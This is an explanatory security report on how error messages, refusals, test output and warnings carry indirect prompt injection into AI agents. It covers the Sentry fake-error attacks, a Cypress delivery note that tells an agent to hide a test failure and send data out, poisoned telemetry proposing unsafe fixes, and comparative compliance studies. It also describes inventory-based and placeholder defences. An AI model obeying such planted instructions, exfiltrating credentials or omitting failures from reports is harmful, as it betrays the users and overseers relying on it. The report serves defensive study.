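# Error messages, refusals and warnings as an attack channel against AI agents

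## How errors, refusals and warnings reach an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. The tools may search the web, edit files, run programs or look up a customer in a database. Many of the results report problems, such as a missing file, two failed tests, a command forbidden by a rule, or a library with a known security flaw. The agent changes its plan in response, as these messages are meant to make it do. Anyone who can write part of such a message, forge one, or cause a genuine one to appear may therefore be able to steer the agent or stop it.

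### Model, harness and context

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page in the Claude developer documentation, explains that the model outputs a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

Engineers call that other software the harness. It runs the model's tool calls, applies permissions and decides what text the model sees. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that the term has no settled definition, and illustrate their own with an agent that does research in a web browser. Its harness lets it search and read pages freely, asks for the user's approval before it signs in, uploads a file or submits a form, retries failed page requests, and stops the run at a time limit. The model's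 weights and the web pages are outside the harness. Reviewers can read the harness of some products directly. For example, OpenAI publishes the source code of the harness behind its coding agent Codex (Bonamy and Choi, 2026, *Codex as a platform*).

The context is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the user's request, and any files, web pages and messages that have come in since. After each tool call, the harness appends the output to the existing prompt and queries the model again with the longer prompt (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). An error from the third call is therefore still in the context at the thirtieth, unless the harness has compacted the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter version. Lopopolo (2026), who describes building a software product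 at OpenAI with Codex in *Harness engineering*, observes that information that never enters the context effectively does not exist for the agent.

A tool result is the text the harness returns to the model after a tool call, whether the call succeeded, failed or was blocked by the harness. A feedback message is any error, refusal, linter or test output, or security warning in the model's context that serves to correct the agent.

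### One failed call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight for 8 March without giving the year. The agent reaches the booking service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

1. The model outputs a request for the booking tool, with a departure date of 8 March in a year that has already passed. Nothing has happened in the world yet.
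2. The harness compares the request with its permission rules. If a rule forbade the booking, the harness would leave the tool alone and write a refusal. Here the rules allow it, and the harness sends the call on.
3. The booking service checks the date, finds it in the past and returns an error. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the standard's specification, has a sample text for this case: "Invalid departure date: must be in the future", followed by today's date. A separate field marks the result as an error.
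4. The harness places that text in the context as the tool result.
5. The model runs again on the longer context and outputs a new request, this time with a date in the future.

If the harness had blocked the call at the second step, the rest would have gone much the same way. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model receives a rejection message as the tool result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Code enforces the block, so no wording in the context can undo it as long as the agent cannot edit its own permission rules. The effect of the rejection message, however, depends entirely on how the model responds to it.

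In the flight example, a programmer at the booking service wrote the text in the third step, probably with a reader in mind. Often nobody writes text specifically for this step. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of documentation for its software kit, explains that when a tool's code crashes with an exception (a program's internal signal that something failed), the kit catches the exception and sends its message to the model as the text of an error. An agent with access to a company's files can therefore receive, word for word, a line that a library's author meant for a programmer's screen.

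### Why an agent cannot ignore these messages

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard separates protocol errors from tool execution errors. Protocol errors concern a malformed request, and the application may withhold them from the model, but it should pass tool execution errors on. Earlier wording left it unclear which kind of error an invalid argument was. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that the standard has since adopted, describes the consequence for the flight booking. The application didn't tell the model why the booking was rejected. In the code editor Cursor, the agent would typically send the same bad date three times before the task failed, although the model could have corrected the date if it had received the error message.

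Some designs cut off the feedback on purpose. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that only selects from a fixed list of actions and receives nothing back from them. A customer service bot might fetch a link to the customer's last order, or point the customer to the page for changing a password. Because no tool result reaches the agent, text in a result cannot steer it, but the agent also cannot find out that an action failed. A less strict design lets the agent read its results but fixes the list of actions before the first one runs. This works for many office tasks, such as reading a calendar and emailing the day's schedule to a colleague, but it is poorly suited to debugging, where the second step depends on what the first one found.

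Most agents now used for programming, research or support read the error messages they receive and act on them. An agent that ignored these messages would be safe from hostile ones, but it would also get stuck after simple mistakes, such as entering a wrong date.

### Four kinds of feedback message

An error reports that a call failed. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, an agent requests a note called "drafts" from a tool that reads notes. The tool returns an error saying that the note doesn't exist and listing the available notes, here only "welcome", which the model can then request. The documentation advises developers to put recovery hints in the error text because the model has nothing else to work from.

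A refusal is the message that the harness returns when it blocks an action. If the browser agent above tried to submit a form without approval, its harness might reply that forms need the user's consent and that reading the page remains allowed. The decision behind a refusal can come from a fixed rule, from a person who declined a prompt, or from a guard classifier, a separate model that judges whether the harness should block a proposed action. (The word has another common use, for a model that declines a user's request. That is a different event, and no harness need be involved in it.)

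A linter checks source code for rule violations without running it, while a test runs the code and compares the outcome with the expected one. In a sample session from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs them, sees three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Linter messages can also tell the agent what to do. Lopopolo describes a team that uses custom linters to enforce file size limits and other rules, and writes their messages to put repair instructions into the agent's context. A harmless message might report that a file exceeds the size limit and advise splitting it in two. *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, an April 2026 article on the same practice, calls such messages "a positive kind of prompt injection".

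A security warning reports a danger. For instance, a dependency scanner checks a project's libraries against a list of known flaws. It might report that the project's image library has a flaw that the next version fixes. Other warnings concern the material the agent is reading, as when a filter marks a web page as suspicious.

Many of these messages, whether from errors, linters or scanners, contain a suggested fix, such as splitting the file, upgrading the library or using the other note. This is convenient for an attacker because the agent regularly receives instructions in its feedback, most of them are good, and following them is usually how the work gets done.

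### Three ways to turn a message against the agent

Security specialists call the general problem indirect prompt injection. Someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads, rather than typing them in directly as a user would. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the system to approve it, and the model follows it. The candidate has no access to the system beyond being able to submit a CV.

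The most ordinary way for an outsider's words to get into a feedback message is for a genuine message to quote them. The note-reading tool's error, for example, lists the names of the existing notes, so anyone allowed to create and name a note can write a few words of the error. File names, log lines, web addresses and customers' comments get into errors in the same way, and researchers have documented real cases. The tool isn't malicious, and its programmer made no obvious mistake, since a helpful error quotes whatever went wrong.

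An outsider can also forge a message by writing text that looks as if it came from the harness, a tool or a security service. For example, a web page could contain text written to look like a browser error. When the agent fetches the page, the fetch succeeds and the fake error arrives inside a successful tool result. Ordinary software would not be fooled, because it checks the field that marks a result as an error and ignores the text. A model also reads the text, and the forgery works if the model treats the text's appearance as evidence of where it came from.

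Finally, an outsider can deliberately trigger a genuine message. For example, an attacker can use up a service's quota, and the service then truthfully reports that it will accept no more calls. This need not involve prompt injection, since the context may contain no instructions from the attacker. A check on who wrote the message will also find nothing wrong, because the service wrote it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the aims of prompt injection as unauthorised tool use, data theft, manipulation of the agent's reasoning or output, and denial of service. For convenience, this section sorts the results of attacks through feedback messages by what the user would eventually notice: the agent did something harmful (including data theft), left out an important fact, or stopped. The examples in the table are invented.

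| | Harmful action | Hidden fact | Stopped work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's words quoted in a genuine message | A customer's note, copied into a database error, leads a support agent to change an account | A file name in a linter's report leads a coding agent to leave that file out of its review | A log line in a crash report leads the agent to treat the job as cancelled |
| Forged message | A web page imitates a tool error, and the suggested fix installs the attacker's software | A comment in some code imitates a scanner's all-clear | An email imitates a refusal from the harness, and the agent abandons a step that its permissions allow |
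| Genuine message set off on purpose | An outsider causes a real failure for which the usual advice is risky, such as switching off a check | A planted phrase trips a content filter, and the harness withholds the whole document | An outsider uses up a service's quota, and the agent's calls fail |

The nine cells are probably not equally likely. Quotation and forgery suit harmful actions because the attacker chooses the words. An attacker who triggers a genuine message cannot choose its wording, so a harmful action follows only where the standard advice happens to be bad in the circumstances. Stopping the agent takes the least effort from an attacker. A permission rule can forbid a payment, but it cannot make an agent continue a task it has wrongly given up. Hidden facts may be the hardest to notice afterwards, because the agent delivers a finished report and the user has little reason to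 look for the missing page.

### Why a label on the text does not bind the model

An obvious remedy is to mark the outsider's words as data, so that the agent reads them without obeying them. This works in ordinary programming. A type system, the rules a programming language uses to track what kind of value each thing is, can reject a program that passes text where the language requires a command. Similarly, with a parameterised query, a database receives the command and the values separately and never runs a value as a command, whatever characters the value contains.

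According to David C, a language model does not distinguish data from instructions internally. It only predicts the next token (the next fragment of text) from all the text so far. Labelling a passage as data just adds more text, which makes some continuations less likely but rules none out. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) makes the same point about separators and source labels, because trusted and untrusted tokens pass through the same inference mechanism. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards institute, says the weakness arises because current agents generally combine a developer's instructions and outside material into one input.

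The interfaces carry some structure. Bolin describes how items in the initial prompt of OpenAI's interface have a role, such as system, developer or user, which indicates how much weight the model should give them. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to return a tool result in a message with the user role, inside its own block, which can carry an error flag. An error from a stranger's server therefore has the same role as the words of the person the agent is working for, and the block distinguishes the two. Developers can train models to respect such markings, and David C accepts that marking external content makes an attack harder. But the markings cannot provide the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

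He therefore compares the model to a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a privileged program that an outsider induces to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He recommends setting limits in ordinary code outside the model. One such limit comes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. This rule is fairly easy to apply to a mailbox full of strangers' emails. It is harder to apply to feedback messages, because so many of them quote text from elsewhere. Taken literally, the rule would reduce a coding agent to a stranger's permissions as soon as a failing test printed a file name that the stranger had chosen.

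## Tracing who can write each message

A rule that lowers an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote a text can only be applied once the writer is known. A feedback message often has several authors. For example, a programmer at a software company wrote the fixed wording, and a server inserted quoted text that a customer may have typed into a form a month earlier.

An inventory lists the feedback messages an agent can receive and records who can write which part of each. Compiling one is dull work, but it requires no attack and no knowledge of how the model behaves. In the cases below, an inventory would probably have exposed the weakness before anyone ran a test.

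### What to write down

The reviewer first collects the messages. The source code of the harness and tools contains the refusals and errors that the team wrote. Library exceptions may not appear there, so the reviewer should also read tool results from past runs. Searching those results for the error flag is not enough, because monitoring services, test reports and log viewers show failures inside successful tool results. All the attacks described below came in that way. Messages that differ only in a quoted value can share a row.

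Each row has four entries:

1. Who wrote the fixed wording. Usually this is a programmer, either on the agent's own team or at a supplier. (If the supplier is hostile, the fixed wording is itself the danger, which is a matter for the section on suggested fixes.)
2. Who controls the quoted text. The reviewer follows each quoted value back to a person who could have typed it. "The database" is not an answer, since a database only stores what somebody entered. The entry should also note how freely that person could write. An outsider can influence the IP address in a log line but cannot put a sentence there, whereas a comment field may hold several paragraphs.
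3. Which role the message arrives in: system, developer, user or tool result, and with or without an error flag. If a tool reformats the text on the way, for instance by turning marks in it into headings, that belongs here too.
4. What the agent should do next, and with which permissions. "Try another date" and "fix the bug, using a terminal" are very different answers.

It is worth adding a fifth entry for who can make the message appear, because in all of the cases below an outsider could.

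In the table, the booking error and the missing note come from the Model Context Protocol's documentation, with some details added for this report. The blocked form is an invented example.

| Message | Fixed wording | Quoted text | Role | Next step | Who can set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking service rejects a past date | Programmer at the booking service | Today's date, from the service's clock | Tool result with error flag | Send a corrected date | The agent, by its own mistake |
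| Note tool cannot find a note | Programmer of the note tool | Names of existing notes, from anyone allowed to create one | Tool result with error flag | Request one of the listed notes | The agent, or anyone allowed to delete a note |
| Harness blocks a form | Developer of the harness | Title of the form, from the website's owner | Tool result | Ask the user for approval | The website's owner, by requiring a form |

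No outsider chose any of the words in the booking error. The missing-note error contains outsiders' words, but the risk is small if the tool limits names to a few characters and the agent can only read notes. The same error would need a much closer look if the agent could also send email. As a rule of thumb, a row needs attention when an outsider controls free text in it and the agent's next step changes something, sends something, or decides what a person sees.

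### Public error reports: the Sentry case

Sentry collects error reports from running applications. A website's code sends the reports from each visitor's browser, so the code has to contain the key for sending them. Sentry calls this key a DSN and documents it as safe to publish because it only allows sending reports. Anyone who opens the page's source can therefore copy the key and report an error that never happened.

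In June 2026 Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents, demonstrated an attack on coding agents connected to Sentry, described in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026). The attacker sends Sentry a fake error event containing formatting marks. When Sentry's MCP server passes the event to the agent, these marks make the attacker's text look the same as Sentry's own template. If a developer asks the agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches the event, treats the false advice as real guidance and runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) lists cloud keys, GitHub tokens and private repository addresses among the data the attacker can then reach.

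Tenet reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests on agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Neither that article nor Muncaster's gives the number of trials. Tenet also writes that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors "in controlled testing". SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says these were AI assistants at more than 100 companies, and that the assistants ran Tenet's test code. So the agents were apparently in use at real companies, and "controlled" seems to refer to the code Tenet had them run.

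The best-known number, 2,388 exposed organisations, counts those with a valid key through which an outsider could inject events. These organisations don't necessarily all have an agent that reads their Sentry reports, let alone one with terminal access.

Tenet told Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one particular string. The filter does little, since an attacker can use other words. Sentry has a case for not fixing the root cause, because the service exists to accept reports from strangers' browsers and has no obvious way to tell a planted crash from a real one. Tenet concludes that the attack can now be caught only in the agent's runtime. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion and has released its own mitigation tool, but the central fact, that strangers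 can write to Sentry, does not depend on Tenet's account.

Tenet also told the agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the code. In an August 2026 interview with TechSpective, Tenet's Barak Sternberg said that once an agent sees what looks like a real problem, it reasons its way to a fix and treats that fix as its own finding, so it never applies the warning about outside data. This is his interpretation, and the interview includes no measurements to support it.

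An inventory row for Sentry would have shown the risk from the start. Sentry's programmers wrote the template, but anyone who can view a web page's source controls the message text, which can be long and formatted. The report arrives as an ordinary tool result without an error flag, because the query to Sentry succeeded. The agent then changes code and runs commands as the developer. Any outsider can trigger a report at any time. A reviewer could have filled in the whole row from Sentry's documentation and the agent's own settings.

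Like Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog use a public key for writing, according to TechSpective. Sternberg advises companies to map where their agents operate, what data they touch and how much of it comes from outside, starting with the tools that read public data. That order makes sense for a team filling in the rows for dozens of connected tools.

### A customer's note in a test report

With Sentry, an outsider has to find a key and send a forged report, but in an experiment from November 2026 they needed only an order form. For *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) built a small orders page and tested it with Cypress, which operates a web application in a browser and compares what appears with what the test's author expected. An agent then triaged the failures by reading them and writing a summary for the team's chat.

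The page should cut delivery notes to 40 characters, and one of the three tests checks that it does. One customer's note was much longer, and the test failed. Cypress printed the expected text and the text it found, including the whole note. The failure message was 620 characters long, and 407 of those (66%) came from the note.

The note began as a delivery instruction and then addressed the AI assistant. It described the failure as a known flaw in the test and asked the assistant to leave it out of the summary. It also asked the assistant to send the failure data to an outside address, call two tools, start the summary with an alert to everyone in the channel, and include in the summary a link carrying the run's data.

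Mikhalev ran the tests 55 times between 8 and 29 November, with three open models. One model acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages, about 95%. The other two did so in only 12 and 9, but they copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote. A person or agent who reads one of these summaries gets the customer's text from a colleague's tool instead of from an order form. The summary therefore needs its own row in the inventory if a second agent reads it.

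Restrictions outside the model stopped every attempt. The agent held no credentials for Cypress, the chat service Slack or Kubernetes, the system that ran the containers. It could read the test run through one interface and post once through a separate notifier. Mikhalev counts five kinds of harm an obedient agent could do, and only two need the network. The agent could hide a failed test just by writing a shorter summary, which a firewall would not detect. The notifier's design record is titled "The notifier writes the facts", which suggests that ordinary code, not the model, supplies the facts about the run.

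The experiment used one note, one page and three open models on a machine without graphics processors, and Mikhalev points out that nobody runs this setup in production. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a current commercial model would obey. The route the note took matters more, and it needs no unusual software. An inventory row for the message would have looked roughly like this:

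| Entry | The Cypress failure message |
|---|---|
| Fixed wording | The programmers of Cypress, and the colleague who wrote the test |
| Quoted text | The text on the page, which comes from the order record, which any customer can fill in. Free text, 407 characters in this case |
| Role | Part of the agent's prompt, with no mark between the test's words and the customer's |
| Next step | Summarise the failures for people who decide whether to release |
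| Who can set it off | A customer with a long delivery note |

The second entry shows the weakness, but a reviewer who stopped at "our own application" would have passed the message as safe. Mikhalev thinks teams made roughly this mistake when they added agents. Test output had gone to dashboards and chat for years without harm, and nobody asked again who controlled the text inside it. The row also shows that the customer both triggered the error and wrote most of it. The fourth entry suggests that if people rely on the summary to decide on a release, a program should produce the list of failed tests.

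### Errors caused on purpose

Mikhalev's imagined customer had to send a note that happened to break a test, but an attacker can also search for errors deliberately. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that diagnose and repair computer systems, a field known as AIOps. These agents read a system's telemetry, which consists of its logs, performance measurements and traces (records of how a request passed from one service to the next). The paper came out in August 2025 and was published by the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

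The attacker in the study has no account on the system and knows nothing about the agent. A program explores the public website and sends requests that are bound to fail, with the attacker's text in the fields. Well-designed applications log failed requests together with the input that caused them, so the text ends up in the logs. On one test application, a social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the planted text. The failed requests also started the agent, because more than 100 web errors in a minute raised an alert that triggered it.

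The planted text contained a false but plausible explanation of the errors and a remedy, but no orders to the agent. Depending on the trial, the remedy would have installed software from an untrusted source, reverted to a version with known security flaws, or weakened a security setting.

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials, five for each combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three remedies. The attack succeeded in 90% of them, meaning that the remedy the agent proposed or executed matched the attacker's. A separate model judged the match, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand. The success rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Both models are old, so the direction of the difference is more informative than the rates themselves.

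The success rate was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel booking application. Outsiders could write only into the web addresses in its traces, and the encoding of those addresses garbled much of the text. This is some evidence for recording both whether an outsider can write and how freely, although an 82% success rate is high enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

For comparison, the researchers planted ten stock phrases from ordinary prompt injection, three times each, in the setting where their own attack had worked best. None succeeded, and in about half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. Detection software did worse than the agents. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every one of the false diagnoses, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. A false diagnosis reads much like a true one, so a filter that judges the wording has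 little to go on. The origin of the text is a better thing to check. (The experiment varied the wording and kept the channel the same, so it can't show whether an instruction gains force from appearing in an error. That takes a controlled comparison with ordinary tool results.)

Having a human approve the remedy may help less than expected, because the agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. Cross-checking the logs against other measurements has a similar weakness, because the attacker's requests really did fail and the error counts rose.

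### Filling in the second entry automatically

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, in effect automates an inventory of quoted text. Before the agent goes into service, the defenders run the same exploring program on their own application, with a unique harmless string in place of the attacker's text. They then search all the telemetry for that string and encoded versions of it. An outsider can write to any field where the string turns up. For each entry with such a field, a language model drafts a template that separates the outsider's field from the rest of the entry. The researchers suggest that a person check the templates.

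At runtime, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of the marked fields before the agent reads them. If an attacker had written a paragraph into a failed login, for example, the agent would see a placeholder such as "User#12" instead. The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell when one user caused forty errors. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

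The researchers acknowledge gaps in AIOpsShield. If the exploring program misses a page, no template covers that page's errors, and some log lines have too little structure for a template. AIOpsShield also does nothing about text from other sources, such as a malicious tool. The test reran only the original attacks, so it doesn't show how the defence would hold up against an attacker who knew about it and searched for an uncovered field. Defenders do have an advantage in that search, since they can read the application's source code and the attacker usually cannot.

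A team can use the harmless string without the rest of the system by putting a different string into each public field of a test copy, then searching for those strings in everything the agent reads. The team also has to make the fields cause errors, not only accept text. In Mikhalev's setup, a ten-character marker would have passed the test and not appeared in any failure message, because the marker had to be longer than 40 characters to cause a failure.

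Later work has largely accepted the premise. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) sets four requirements for telemetry that agents read, including that outside strings such as exception messages be isolated. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to. It recommends that an agent's records hold identifiers, hashes and labels with pointers to the content, because storing everything is too expensive. Such records would also help keep an inventory current, since a label from an unlisted source would show that a row is missing.

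*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on cloud logs with 32 planted instructions, five trials each. Models ran the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). One model removed an obviously malicious part and ran the rest. When prompted not to carry out fixes, most models dropped to 0%, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials.

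Tenet, by contrast, found that instructions did not help, but its agents had to recognise which text was untrusted, while Shah's only had to refrain from a type of action. Although the setups differ too much for a firm comparison, the results suggest that narrowing the agent's next step (the fourth entry) may work better than warning the model about the second entry.

### What removing the quoted text costs

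Mikhalev rejects filtering, arguing that no filter can tell instructions from data in free text and that one strict enough to try would remove the error context the agent needs. The first objection doesn't apply to AIOpsShield, which removes everything an outsider could have written and doesn't try to recognise instructions. The second objection is more serious for AIOpsShield because it removes harmless text too.

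Pasquini and colleagues tested whether AIOpsShield makes the agent less successful when no attack is under way, using 12 diagnosis and repair tasks with three runs per task. According to their table, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and in 17 of 36 with it. They call the difference statistically insignificant, which is fair, but the test was unlikely to detect a moderate loss. In five of the tasks the agent failed every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not show a loss, and the remaining runs are too few to rule out a drop of, say, ten percentage points. More importantly, the 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and an unregistered database user, and neither has much to do with what a member of the public typed.

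The objection is weak for faults of that kind, because the cause lies in the system's settings and the text of a stranger's failed request rarely helps explain it. The objection is stronger for bugs that depend on the input, such as the one with the overlong delivery note. If a bare placeholder replaces the note, the agent can't see why the test failed. But it could see why without the customer's words if it were told that the page showed 407 characters instead of 40, and ordinary code can count characters. AIOpsShield's placeholders don't include such measurements, but adding them looks easy.

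Diagnosing some bugs requires the text itself, such as when an unusual character breaks an import. For these, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a compromise, used in a system that investigates intrusions into cloud storage. The system separates the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that a client supplies. It shortens the client's text, neutralises special characters and adds markers around the text, then passes it to the model with a statement that it is data. Shortening probably provides much of the protection, since a false diagnosis with a remedy takes up some space. The markers and the statement provide no guarantee, for the reasons David C gives.

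Another option is to pass the text on unless a detector flags it. Shah found that Microsoft's detector caught only one of the 32 planted instructions and Google's caught none, although both detected the same instructions outside a log. A purpose-built detector can do much better. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports that a filter for security logs raised the share of injections caught from 25.0% to 94.5%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The paper used its own test material. Because about one injection in eighteen still got through, the system lets the model choose only from a closed list of actions, which separate software turns into commands.

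The choice can therefore differ from row to row. If the outsider's text doesn't affect the diagnosis, replacing it with a placeholder loses little. If only the text's length or type matters, code can supply the length or type. If an agent has to read the text itself, its next step should be narrow, such as writing a summary or picking from a fixed list. AIOpsShield also leaves the raw logs untouched, so an engineer can look up the original text when the placeholder is not enough.

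## Testing whether an agent obeys instructions inside an error

An inventory shows who could place an instruction in an error, but not whether the agent would follow it. The source code can't show that either. In Mikhalev's Cypress experiment, given the same text, one model nearly always acted on the customer's note and two others rarely did.

A reviewer will also want to know whether such an instruction is more dangerous in an error than in an ordinary tool result. If it is, errors need their own safeguards; otherwise, a team can extend to errors the safeguards it already uses for web pages and emails. The experiments with Cypress and with planted telemetry did not compare errors with ordinary tool results.

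### One hostile tool and four models

*VATS* (Patel and Pai, June 2026) compares instructions inside an error with instructions inside a successful result. The attacker controls one tool, which searches a codebase. The agent is a developer's assistant that can also send email, read files, post data to a web address and log in. Its standing instructions are neutral about failures, so it may retry, try something else or ask the user. When the agent searches the code, the hostile tool returns an error with an instruction to email a list of the user's files to an outside address. Three other messages instead put an instruction to email data to an outside address inside the result of a successful search.

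Patel and Pai recorded three things about each reply:

- compliance, meaning that the model took the action the attacker wanted
- failure to flag, meaning that the model did not point out the instruction as suspicious
- abandoned task, meaning that the model gave up the search the user had asked for

They called the models directly, without a commercial harness. A program then varied the first error over several rounds, changing one property at a time and carrying the most successful versions forward, until each model had received 39 or 40 versions. The table gives the compliance rates.

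| Model | Successful results (three messages) | First error version | All error versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Mean | 16.7% | 50% | 46% |

Models that followed an instruction inside an error mostly did not flag it. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder never flagged an instruction they had followed, while GPT-5.5 flagged 44% of the ones it followed. When a model complied, it also dropped the user's search about 80% of the time.

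The figures for abandoned tasks are harder to interpret. Qwen3-Coder did not send the email after the first error, but it did give up the search, so an attack that steals nothing may still stop the work. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also abandoned the task after all three comparison messages, even though the search had succeeded in those cases. A failed search can also leave an agent with little to report, whether or not the error contains an instruction. The study had no harmless error as a control, so its results can't separate these causes.

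### Whether errors triple compliance

Patel and Pai report that moving an instruction into an error triples its success rate, from 16.7% to 50%, but these rates come from very few attempts. Four models received three comparison messages each, and 2 of those 12 attempts worked, both on Qwen3-Coder. The first error worked on 2 of the 4 models. Fisher's exact test puts the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large at about 0.24, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

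Compliance also changed differently across models, so the average doesn't describe any of them. It rose from 0% to 100% for GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, stayed at 0% for GPT-5.5, and fell from 67% to 0% for Qwen3-Coder.

The study's other headline figure, compliance of up to 100%, has a different problem. It is the result for the best of about 40 error versions per model, whereas the comparison messages never varied. A search through many versions will turn up successes even where they are rare. Suppose that instructions in successful results really worked only 5% of the time. If each version were an independent try, 40 of them would still include at least one success 87% of the time, and the "best" comparison message would then score 100% too. (The search did not have to be long. Every model complied with at least one version from the first round of changes. But the comparison side got no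 search at all.)

The instructions on the two sides also differed slightly. The paper calls them identical, but the examples in its appendix request different data and give different reasons for sending it. These differences may explain some of the gap.

A small follow-up in the appendix keeps more variables constant. Patel and Pai gave GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five pairs of messages, three times each, and compared the models' written reasoning. GLM-5.1 treated the instruction as a routine part of the procedure in 53% of its traces for structured errors and in none of those for the comparison messages. However, the comparison traces that Patel and Pai quote also mention an error message or an exceeded limit, so the follow-up seems to compare a structured error with the same text in plain form, rather than with a success message. The five messages had also already worked as errors on at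 least one model, which biases the comparison in favour of errors.

Patel and Pai suggest that errors put models into a "corrective reasoning mode", in which fixing the problem displaces suspicion, but they call this mode speculative. There is stronger evidence that an instruction in a tool error can lead each of these four models to send data to a stranger when no harness intervenes, and the first version was enough for two of them. The study does not establish that the error made the difference, and a risk assessment shouldn't rely on the factor of three.

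### Other evidence on errors

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The nearest large data set comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final answer. Overall, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Among the 14,279 attempts that faked an error and a recovery procedure, the rate was 3.7%, whereas a tripling would have meant more than 9%.

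This comparison also has weaknesses. Participants chose their own tactics, so skilled attackers may have preferred some over others. A language model labelled the tactics afterwards, with about four labels per attempt. The fake errors appeared in emails, files and other material, while the error in the June study came from the tool itself. The competition is therefore better evidence about forged messages than about genuine errors that contain hostile text. It gives little reason to think that posing as an error makes a forged message much more effective.

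In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) had coding agents set up small software projects, one of which contained an error message recommending an unrelated package. They tested nine combinations of harness and model ten times each, and no agent installed the package in any of the 90 runs. Agents noticed that the project's own dependency lists did not mention it, and that the repository already contained the supposedly missing module. The same agents often accepted bad instructions from a README or a requirements file, so the error message was less persuasive in this experiment. However, the count of 90 somewhat overstates the agents' resistance, because with Codex the import often worked at once and the error never appeared.

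Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested errors written without malicious intent. They gave five OpenAI models errors containing well-meant advice that the agents could not follow. When a login had expired and the error only stated the cause, the agents finished 82% of the tasks. When the error included one more sentence, an instruction to run a terminal command that the agents had no way to run, they finished 45%. GPT-6 Astra dropped from 75% to 6%, usually because it stopped and left the repair to the user, although it had a login tool. Astra's drop was far larger than that of the older GPT-5.5, so a team can't assume that a newer model will be less affected by instructions in an error.

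These results may differ because the agents could check some messages but not others. In the tests by Xu and Wu, the wording of the error hardly mattered when the mistake lay in the agent's own call, such as a number in the wrong format. The agent could see what to change, and recovery stayed within four percentage points of the rate for a bare "Operation failed." Wording mattered a great deal for expired logins, missing permissions and rate limits, where the agent had only the message to go on. Similarly, the agents that refused the unrelated package could look it up in the project's files, whereas the models in the June study had no independent way to learn whether their login had expired. None of these studies set out to test this explanation, and they differ in many other ways, but it gives testers a reason to start with errors that the agent cannot verify.

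### The same messages inside finished products

Patel and Pai also tried their messages on two coding agents as developers use them, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Neither agent complied, and both flagged the instruction as an attempt to steal data.

Patel and Pai offer two explanations for why the agents resisted. The first is the safeguards, which were instruction files in the repository and harness rules that single out commands needing the user's approval. The second is that both agents had their own search command, so when the hostile tool failed, they used that command to search the code and finished the task. Patel and Pai add that the agents might not have resisted without this alternative.

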